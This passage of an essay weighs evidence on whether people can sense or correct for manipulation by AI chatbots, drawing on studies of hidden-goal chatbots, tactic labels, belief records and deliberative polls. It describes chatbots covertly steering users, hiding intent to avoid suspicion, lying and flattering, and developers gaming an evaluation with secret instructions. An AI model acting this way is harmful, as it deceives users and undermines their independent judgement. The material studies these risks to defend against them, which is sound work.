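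One objection is that she doesn't need to tell them apart by feeling. She could recheck the argument whenever she notices that her mind has changed, and large changes, which matter most, should be the easiest to notice. Voters in the 2016 campaign remembered which candidate they had supported much better than how much they had liked each one. People also often say that an AI changed their minds. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of 4,088 conversations with language models, 44 percent of those who discussed American political issues said the conversation had "changed their views". Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10, which includes random error.

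Noticing a change is a reason to check, but not a useful sign of manipulation. The changes in that study were correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length, so much of the influence may have been healthy. If 44 percent of people notice a change after honest conversations and, say, 60 percent do after manipulative ones, noticing a change should raise the woman's suspicion only from 50 to 58 percent. She would also miss small shifts, which could in principle add up, although the eight-week experiment with covert arguments about basic income found only a tiny effect.

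### Whether people could learn to feel it

There is little evidence that bad advice feels different from good advice. Sabour and colleagues had participants rate how sound the chatbot was on a ten-point scale. In conversations about purchases, the neutral chatbot scored 7.58 and the one with a hidden harmful goal scored 7.45. In conversations about emotional difficulties, the scores were 7.18 and 7.76. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of up to about a point, but it found no sign that bad advice felt less sound.

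People might learn to notice more. They learn many difficult distinctions, such as telling birds apart by their song, when someone promptly tells them whether they were right. The closest evidence that this could work for manipulation comes from the experiment with Smith and colleagues' interface, which labelled a chatbot's tactics. The labels greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. Several people who tried an early version said the labels matched what they had already sensed, so people may have a faint sense of manipulation that training could strengthen. But a label can also lead people to believe afterwards that they had already sensed something.

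The experiment did not test whether the labels taught people to recognise the tactics on their own, because the labels appeared after the chatbot's third reply and stayed for the rest of the conversation. To test that, researchers would have to remove the labels and see whether participants could recognise a different chatbot's tactics.

Such training would also need a reliable source of feedback. Smith and colleagues had one because their chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed its choice. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only .35 to .49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at .01 to .11. So a trainer could tell people which tactics a chatbot had used in staged conversations, where its plan is known, but not reliably in everyday conversations.

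### What a rare suspicion is worth

Even a rare feeling could be useful if it is right when it occurs. In Sabour and colleagues' study, 13.2 percent of participants who discussed purchases with the hidden-goal chatbot voiced suspicion, compared with none who discussed them with the neutral one. Suppose the woman starts with even odds that an adviser is manipulative, and that these percentages are her chances of becoming suspicious of a manipulative adviser and a neutral one.

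If she has no suspicion, the probability that the adviser is manipulative is

0.868 ÷ (0.868 + 1) ≈ 0.46

so feeling that nothing is wrong has lowered it only from 50 to about 46 percent. If she does become suspicious, the raw figures make manipulation certain, because nobody suspected the neutral chatbot.

The next table repeats the calculation for other chatbots. For the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the comparison is the chatbot with neutral descriptions, and participants count as suspicious if they reported bias or steering when asked.

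| Steering chatbot | Suspicion of it | Suspicion of the neutral chatbot | Probability of steering if suspicious | If not suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, hidden goal | 13.2% | 0% | 100% on the raw figures | 46% |
| Purchases, hidden goal plus tactics | 28.9% | 0% | 100% on the raw figures | 42% |
| Emotional difficulties, hidden goal | 8.1% | 2.6% | 76% | 49% |
| Books, persuading | 22.3% | 10.7% | 68% | 47% |
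| Books, told to hide its intent | 14.6% | 10.7% | 58% | 49% |

The figures for an absence of suspicion hardly vary, and they would change little even with considerable error in the data. The 13.2 percent is 5 of 38 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 28 percent. Across that range, a person who suspects nothing still has a 42 to 49 percent probability of having been manipulated.

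The certainty that comes with suspicion is much less secure, because only 40 people used the neutral chatbot for purchases and none of them suspected it. Even if 7 percent of all users would wrongly suspect it, nobody in a group of 40 would do so about one time in 18. At that false-alarm rate, suspicion would raise the probability of manipulation to only 65 percent. At a rate of 2.5 percent, it would be 84 percent, and either probability is high enough to justify stopping.

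Sabour and colleagues' participants also volunteered their suspicions, and only after finishing all three conversations. A direct question would probably have produced more reports from manipulated people, but also more false alarms, as in the book experiment. The timing matters for a policy of stopping, because a suspicion that arises only after someone has made her choice comes too late.

The even odds are also an assumption. If only one adviser in 20 is manipulative and the false alarm rate is 2.5 percent, a person who becomes suspicious would be right only about 22 percent of the time. It might still be sensible for her to stop, since she would lose little by abandoning a conversation about fitness trackers. But it would be a mistake to treat a lack of suspicion as a sign that the adviser is safe.

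### How far to go back

Someone who rightly suspects manipulation and wants to correct for it must also decide how far to go back. A calculation with figures from two different studies gives an idea of the problem. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points when they saw no label. The students whom Wolfe and Williams tested remembered only about a quarter of the change that followed a text against their beliefs. If people felt the same fraction of the chatbot's effect and took back all of what they felt, the remaining influence would be

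12.6 − (0.25 × 12.6) = 9.45

or about 9.5 points.

The result is only an illustration. It combines data from British adults just after a conversation with data from American students recalling a rating from weeks before, and it attributes the whole 12.6-point shift to the chatbot. If people felt a third of the shift and took that part back, 8.4 points would remain. If they felt two-thirds, 4.2 would remain. They would have to feel at least half of the shift for this to work as well as the intent disclosure, which left a shift of 6.3 points. People who read that disclosure learned something about the chatbot that they could not have found in their own thoughts, and they did not have to work out how far they had moved.

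A partial correction is still better than none if the influence was bad, so self-monitoring may help even if it doesn't give the exact size of a shift. If people feel only a quarter of a shift, the woman might try to correct all of it by taking back four times what she feels. That would work if everyone felt exactly a quarter, but individuals differ. Someone who moved but felt nothing would correct nothing. Another person might not have moved at all but think she moved by 3 points because she expects chatbots to be persuasive. She would go back 12 points and end up further from her own view than if she had made no correction.

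She also cannot estimate how far her beliefs have moved by counting the manipulative tactics she spots. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful or helpful. The researchers then used language models to look for manipulation and persuasion, with instructions from four existing detection systems. What the models detected did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

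Some of that failure may be due to noise, since random error makes up much of one person's before–after difference. But the shifts were not all noise, because language models' direct predictions of them had correlations of about .3 to .5. Those predictions were also consistently biased, with some models overestimating the change and others underestimating it. A person might be better than software at judging tactics used on her. But an obvious tactic can have no effect, and a plain statement that happens to answer her main worry can change her belief a lot.

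### Persuaders that avoid suspicion

People's instincts about manipulation come mostly from dealing with other people, and a persuader can be designed to avoid triggering those instincts. Its designers don't need to understand how suspicion works. A company could try a thousand versions of a sales chatbot and keep the ones with high sales and few complaints.

Smith and colleagues tried an early chatbot on 12 people, who often recognised its manipulative intent without help. A handful of interviews was enough for the researchers to see what gave the chatbot away. Since labels add little when the manipulation is obvious, the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. It used at most one tactic per reply, dropped any tactic after three uses and backed off when the person resisted.

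The best objection to this part of the argument is that avoiding suspicion makes chatbots less persuasive. In the book experiment, the chatbots told to hide their intent aroused less suspicion but were also less persuasive, and they gave up some of their most effective methods. Without the instruction to hide, they tailored descriptions of sponsored books to the reader 65 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. With it, the difference was 33 points. They also nearly stopped giving the other books perfunctory descriptions. In a statistical analysis, changes of this kind accounted for 57 percent of the fall in sponsored choices.

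Self-monitoring by some customers might protect others who never become suspicious. If a few alert customers complain, a company that fears complaints has to restrain its chatbot with everyone. This works only if the company has something to lose, such as its reputation or repeat business, so it does not protect people from a fraudster who needs to succeed only once.

Salvi and colleagues told each model to be subtle, but did not search for the versions that sold the most while arousing the least suspicion. Such a search might recover some of the persuasiveness that the models lost by being subtle.

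### Can reflection check itself?

In *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright*, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith (2019) gives a more general reason to doubt that people can protect themselves by examining their own minds. He observes that people form most of their beliefs without reflecting on them, but sometimes stop to ask whether they should believe something. He argues that this reflection is another fallible mental process with its own biases, so it can have the same faults it is supposed to find in unreflective thought.

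He bases this on experiments in psychology. A review of *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes his description of some reflective processes as "sub-personal cognitive yes-men", which make people more confident in their beliefs without making the beliefs more reliable. Other reflective processes may improve matters or make them worse, and he calls reflection "a mixed bag". If a person's reflection approves 95 percent of her true beliefs and 90 percent of her false ones, its approval should raise her confidence in a doubtful belief from 50 to only 51 percent, though she may feel much surer than that.

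A persuader can make this worse by influencing the standards a person uses to check herself. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that only people with money at stake complain about congestion charges. When she asks herself whether she has been fair to the other side, she remembers the shopkeepers' complaints and dismisses them as self-interested. She concludes that her new view is fair because she is relying on something else the chatbot told her.

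Kornblith also argues that if a belief is justified only after reflection has approved it, the approving judgement is itself a belief that needs approval, and so on without end. At some point, the woman has to rely on a judgement she has not checked. This is an objection to requiring reflection for every justified belief, but not to checking some beliefs.

Ambardekar (2024) points out that Kornblith treats reliability as the only thing that gives reflection its value for knowledge. That assumption is fair here, because protection against manipulation is a matter of reliability. Others see further value in reflection. John Stuart Mill thought critical reflection central to understanding one's beliefs, and Smithies (2016), in *Reflection On*, defends a role for reflection in explaining what makes a belief justified. They may well be right, and the woman may understand her support for the charge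 better after thinking it through.

It is more useful to ask whether reflection makes the same mistakes as the thinking it checks, because a faulty check can still help if it makes different ones. If reflection caught a third of the beliefs that manipulators had planted and rejected very few sound ones, it would be worth the effort. Kornblith's "mixed bag" is compatible with that. But the congestion-charge example shows how manipulation can remove this advantage, because the same influence produces the belief and disables the check.

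*Critical Notice of Hilary Kornblith's On Reflection* argues that the book is ambiguous about what reflection is, which undermines some of its criticisms of it. Other defenders of reflection distinguish asking "what do I believe, and why?" from asking "what should I believe?". The experiments show that people are often wrong about why they came to believe something, but that does not prevent them from considering the evidence again and deciding what it supports.

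### Inspecting the argument instead

This distinction suggests a different defence. The woman could ask whether the charge would really make buses faster, instead of whether she feels manipulated. She would check the chatbot's claims where she can and think about what it left out. Because she would be forming a fresh judgement, she wouldn't need to remember her earlier view or estimate how far she had moved from it.

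Examining an argument and noticing its effect on oneself appear to be separate skills. In their first experiment, Wolfe and Williams timed how long students spent on each sentence and calculated how much they slowed down for sentences that supported one side. The slowdown had a correlation of only .02 with how accurately students later recalled their original belief. Slowing down is a rough measure of careful reading, but the result fits the finding that students who understood the text better were no better at recalling what they had believed before.

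A conversation can also contain signs of steering that the reader does not feel. Salvi and colleagues found that the openly persuasive chatbot described sponsored books with about 67 more words than other books. The one that hid its intent used 29 more, and the one with neutral instructions showed no such difference. A shopper could compare these lengths without any insight into her own mind. The persuasive methods and features of wording that the researchers measured accounted statistically for over 90 percent of the difference in sponsored choices between open and hidden persuasion, so the text contained most of what set the more effective chatbot apart.

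Few shoppers would know to look for this, and a long description may just mean the book suits them. A chatbot could also learn to write descriptions of equal length. Some questions about a text are hard even for trained readers, and the researchers who labelled tactics had poor agreement with one another. If a claim can be looked up, it is easier to judge whether it is true than whether it is a manipulative appeal to authority.

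Alexander's experience with Velikovsky shows the limits of this approach. He inspected the arguments rather than his feelings, but he still found each side obviously correct in turn because he didn't know enough about ancient history to see what was wrong with either. The woman is better placed to judge the congestion charge because she can find out whether buses became faster in cities that introduced one. But if the chatbot cited a traffic model she couldn't follow, she would be in Alexander's position, and she would have little reason to change her mind just because its argument seemed sound.

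## Written records, feedback and other outside checks

Even if the woman can't follow a traffic model, she can write down her view before she opens the chatbot, find out how often the chatbot has been right about other things, or ask somebody else. None of this requires her to notice anything about her own mind. But somebody has to keep the record, grade the chatbot's answers or choose the second opinion, and that person may have an interest in the result.

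### What a dated record shows

Suppose she makes a note before the conversation: "3 March. Congestion charge: support 50 out of 100, not very sure. For: cleaner air. Against: hard on people who have to drive to work." Afterwards she writes down 61 and gives faster buses as her main reason. She remembers starting at 58, but she can see from the note that she started at 50, so her rating rose by 11 points. She can also see that faster buses were not among her original reasons.

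She can't tell from the two entries whether it should have risen, because they could be the same after an honest conversation or a manipulative one. She still has to check the argument itself.

One pair of ratings is also noisy enough that random error alone could produce her whole rise. The written reasons help because a new argument is easier to recognise than a small shift on a slider. If she logged 20 conversations on different subjects and averaged her movement towards the chatbot's position, the typical error would shrink from about 11 points to about 2.5 (11 divided by the square root of 20). She could then estimate how far she tends to move, but not how far she would have moved by thinking about the subjects on her own.

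Michael Wolfe is one of the psychologists who found that readers misremember their earlier beliefs. In an article from his university, GVSU, he suggests that patients fill in a questionnaire at every doctor's visit, so that doctors need not rely on patients' memories of how they used to feel. He adds that people who don't notice their beliefs changing may conclude that their beliefs are more fixed than they are. A log of their beliefs could also correct that impression.

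### Whether a reminder helps or only anchors

Seeing an earlier rating of a belief can affect the next one. In the 2022 conference poster *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs*, Hart, Russell and colleagues studied 324 undergraduates who had rated how strongly they believed that more gun control would reduce gun violence. The students later read a text that supported or opposed their view. Some then confirmed their earlier rating, others were given a false rating to confirm, and the rest did neither.

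Students who confirmed their true rating changed their beliefs less than the others. Overall, students were very bad at telling true ratings from false ones, and 91 percent accepted the true one while 82 percent accepted the false one. If a student is equally likely to see either, her saying "yes, that was mine" raises the probability that the rating is hers from 50 to about 53 percent.

*Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs* (Wolfe, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with similar results. The gun control experiment closely resembles the poster's and is probably the same study. An unfinished version from 2020, *Does Misinformation About Past Beliefs Influence Current Beliefs?*, probably reports that study too, but found no overall effect of confirming a past belief. The television violence experiment seems to be the one Hessler and colleagues wrote up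 ten years earlier. So the evidence probably comes from two experiments, and in one of them the effect was not visible in the early data.

Hessler and colleagues thought the reminded students wanted to appear consistent, which is plausible because an experimenter had just sat down with each student and read the old answer aloud. But a false rating had no detectable effect, even though most students accepted it. If students only wanted to match the rating they were given, or were simply anchored by it, a false rating should have pushed them further towards a text they disagreed with, because it was the opposite of what they had believed. Perhaps a true rating also reminds students of some of the reasons behind it, which a false one can't do.

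The smaller change is not necessarily an improvement. The researchers did not test whether reminded students ended up with more accurate beliefs, and a reminder might hold people back from a sound argument as much as from a misleading one. A sensible precaution is for the woman to write down her present view and reasons before she opens the old entry, so that the old number can't influence the new one. She can then compare the two entries to see how her view changed, and use the evidence to judge whether the change was an improvement.

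### When somebody else keeps the record

A written record of someone's earlier views protects them only if nobody has tampered with it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at Lund University in which 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, yet they let 52 percent of the altered ones stand.

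A few minutes later, participants rated the statements again on paper. On a 100-point scale, their ratings of the altered statements had moved 12.8 points further towards the false answer than their ratings of the unaltered ones. After a week the difference was 4.6 points. When people had accepted an alteration, 73 percent of their new ratings were on the wrong side of the scale within minutes and 41 percent a week later, compared with 11 and 12 percent for unaltered answers. These percentages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted changes to answers they had been less sure of. The change was larger when participants had to explain the false answer as well as read it out. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern with another 232 people.

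The false answers may have had more effect here than in the gun-control experiment because participants saw what looked like a mark they had made only minutes earlier and had to say what it meant. Results on voting are mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), Swedish voters detected no more than 22 percent of altered survey answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), an Argentine study, found no change in voting intentions and contrasts this with the Swedish result.

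The woman should therefore keep the note herself, on paper or in a file the chatbot can't edit. A company that stored her ratings could use them to influence her without falsifying any. If accurate reminders of earlier ratings reduce belief change, the company could show her the old rating after conversations that moved her away from its client's position, and withhold it after conversations that moved her closer.

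### Learning from an adviser's record

A record of a chatbot's answers might help a user decide how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as it is on day 10; the answer is day 9, not day 5. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

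The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. It established a track record over the first four conversations by being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of people who adopted its answer then.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
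|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 420 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Same experiment | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 263 adults, confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Same experiment, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The table leaves out half of the 420 students, who had only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The comparison between 67 and 21 percent shows that people can learn from an adviser's mistakes if someone tells them the right answers. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48 percent, and one that had been right every time persuaded 38 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the wrong model's record clearly didn't count against it much.

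Even with feedback, students who were unsure of their answer followed the consistently wrong model 61 percent of the time, when about 40 percent would have switched by chance. They knew the model was unreliable, rating how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, but thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Feedback can show that an adviser is wrong without showing why, and the reason matters when judging whether the influence was fair.

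Even without feedback, students were more likely to accept the model's answer when it was right. In the early conversations of the larger student experiment, 81 percent of students who disagreed with the model were won over when it argued for the right answer, compared with 48 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Yet the students who had resisted the false arguments did not become more sceptical of the model later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

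In that experiment, the last answer the model argued for was always false, and the participant had been confident of the true one. So a previously honest model talked the 67 percent who received feedback and switched out of something they knew. Without feedback, the same model persuaded 38 percent, which suggests that confirming its earlier answers made its one false answer more persuasive. The comparison also suggests that people can gain trust in AI, and that somebody could exploit this by being right about the things people check. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI mostly starts high and is lost rather than gained, which fits the students who were unsure of their answers.

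Hints that only named an answer also lost influence when feedback showed they were wrong, falling from 25 percent for a reliable source to 6 percent for an unreliable one. People may have been learning how reliable the adviser was rather than building a relationship with it. The experiments are good evidence that feedback matters. But they used hard questions, short sessions and no reward for accuracy, and three of the four samples were students at one American university, so they are a poor guide to how often people would follow a bad adviser in ordinary life.

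### Questions without an answer key

Nobody can tell the woman after each conversation whether supporting the congestion charge was correct, but she can check part of the case for it. If the chatbot predicts that buses will be 15 percent faster within a year, she can write that down and look up the figures a year later. The result will be hard to interpret, because by then the city may have bought new buses or fuel prices may have risen. But a long list of such predictions would still help her judge how honest the chatbot is about facts.

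She can't learn from such a list how to weigh faster buses against lost trade for small shops. On that question she will always be like the students who got no feedback. Jones and colleagues expect their results to hold for similar reasoning questions but doubt that they hold where people have strong views tied to their identity, so the 48 percent doesn't carry over. People may resist more in politics and ethics. But it is still hard to learn that an adviser is bad when nothing ever proves it wrong.

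Without feedback, people may judge advisers by how confidently the advisers agree with them, as they did in earlier work cited by Jones and colleagues. This works reasonably well if people's own first answers are mostly right. On a moral question, it means trusting whoever shares their opinion, and a chatbot can easily appear to share it. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattery was the only tactic in the model's opening message that predicted success. They did not assign it at random, so they can't say that it caused the success.

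A good record on factual questions may not carry over to other topics. A chatbot could answer physics questions honestly and slant every answer about its owner's business. Whoever writes the answer key also decides which sources look reliable. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the key and had no stake in the outcome, but a company that graded its own chatbot would have one.

### Comparing AI influence with public deliberation

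People who don't agree on the correct answer to a question might still agree on a good way to change one's mind. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as the standard for this. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. In them, a random sample of citizens state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their opinions again.

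The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six leading AI models. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with it, and the rest talked with it about travel. Average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the policy discussions as it had in the polls. The researchers detected no such link among people who had talked about travel, so neither thinking about the proposals twice nor simply chatting with an AI explains the pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

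But the conversations with AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the polls had narrowed the gap between them by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the conversations, while the polls had made them less so. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the models told people what they wanted to hear. Two processes can shift the average opinion in the same direction and still affect people on opposite sides quite differently.

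*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) bases its comparison on the stated assumption that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. There is reason to believe this, since participants hear from people who disagree with them and, according to earlier studies, learn facts. Opponents can also accept such a procedure more easily than a list of correct opinions.

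It is still an assumption that these polls are a sound check on chatbots. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing, and participants may go along with a confident member of their group. Kroner Dale and colleagues admit that a different random sample might have changed its views differently. Language models have also probably read much of the expert writing behind the briefings. If that writing is biased, the polls and the chatbots will agree because they share the bias.

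A chatbot can also easily match the direction of a poll's effect by bad means. If a poll moved support for a carbon target up by half a point, a chatbot that used invented statistics to move it up by half a point would match perfectly. One that truthfully reported a discovery made since the poll might move people the other way and look harmful. A clear mismatch is therefore worth investigating, but a match doesn't show that the influence was fair. Kroner Dale and colleagues likewise recommend using the measure alongside tests of accuracy and balance, and they don't want developers to optimise their models for a high score.

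Developers would be tempted to optimise anyway if the score appeared in the documents they publish with each model, as the researchers hope it will. The plan to screen new models with simulated users would make this easier, since a company could run the simulation until its model passed. Secret instructions are a simpler way round the test. The experiment asked the models to act as discussion partners, so a good result is weak evidence of how the same model will behave after the camera company has given it secret instructions. The woman also cannot use a national average to find out whether her own 11 points were justified.

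### Labels on manipulative tactics

Labels in the chat window fit her situation better, because they concern the conversation she is having. The labels Smith and colleagues tested reduced the average movement towards a harmful goal from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3, and people who saw them thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions. Their intention to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics. Participants' confidence in their new belief rose by about 11 points with or without the labels.

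Users could benefit without confronting the chatbot. In 40 percent of their messages they carried on with the conversation, and they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. People who mostly carried on moved further towards the chatbot's goal, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

But the labels came from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator has no reason to share. So the experiment shows what good labels could do if they were available, but it didn't test a way to produce them without the chatbot's cooperation.

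Such a product would also need an independent owner. A company that labelled its own chatbot could leave its most profitable tactics unlabelled, and users might then take the absence of labels as proof that the advice was safe. Smith and colleagues also worry that people who feel protected will stay in a harmful conversation they would do better to leave. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not measure how many would have left earlier.

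### Waiting, or asking someone else

Some influence fades with time. The effect of the altered survey answers fell by about two-thirds in a week, and the effect of the covert arguments about social media fell by about 40 percent in three weeks. But the shifts in moral judgement reported in the Hong Kong experiment had not faded after two weeks. None of these studies compared people who decided at once with people who waited, so they don't show that waiting leads to better decisions. A persuader can also counter a delay by making an offer that expires the same day or by raising the subject again the next day.

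A second adviser who argues the other side could supply what the first one left out. Jones and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which a debate format gave the truth a stronger advantage than they found with a single adviser, and they would like to see it tried on everyday factual questions. Simply asking another chatbot may help less than it seems to, because the six models in *DeliberationBench* moved people in similar ways. The woman would do better to tell the second chatbot to make the best case against the charge. She would also do better to pick one from a different company, since a provider that wanted her to support the charge could give her a weak opponent.

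Other people are less persuasive than AI, at least when they argue about physics puzzles with strangers. In the last conversation of the experiment with human advisers, the advisers persuaded 65 percent of participants when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood. For the AI, the figures were 78 and 63 percent. The gap between truth and falsehood was therefore 32 points for people and 15 for the AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The human advisers also knew less. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. A friend may therefore be useful for testing an argument, even if they are a poor source on traffic models.

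Deliberative polls are the best evidence here that talking with other people changes opinions differently from talking with a chatbot. But they combine discussion with briefings and experts, and none of the participants were recovering from an AI's influence. Talking with other people also doesn't guarantee independent opinions. In the bussing experiment, one member of each discussion group secretly worked for the researchers.
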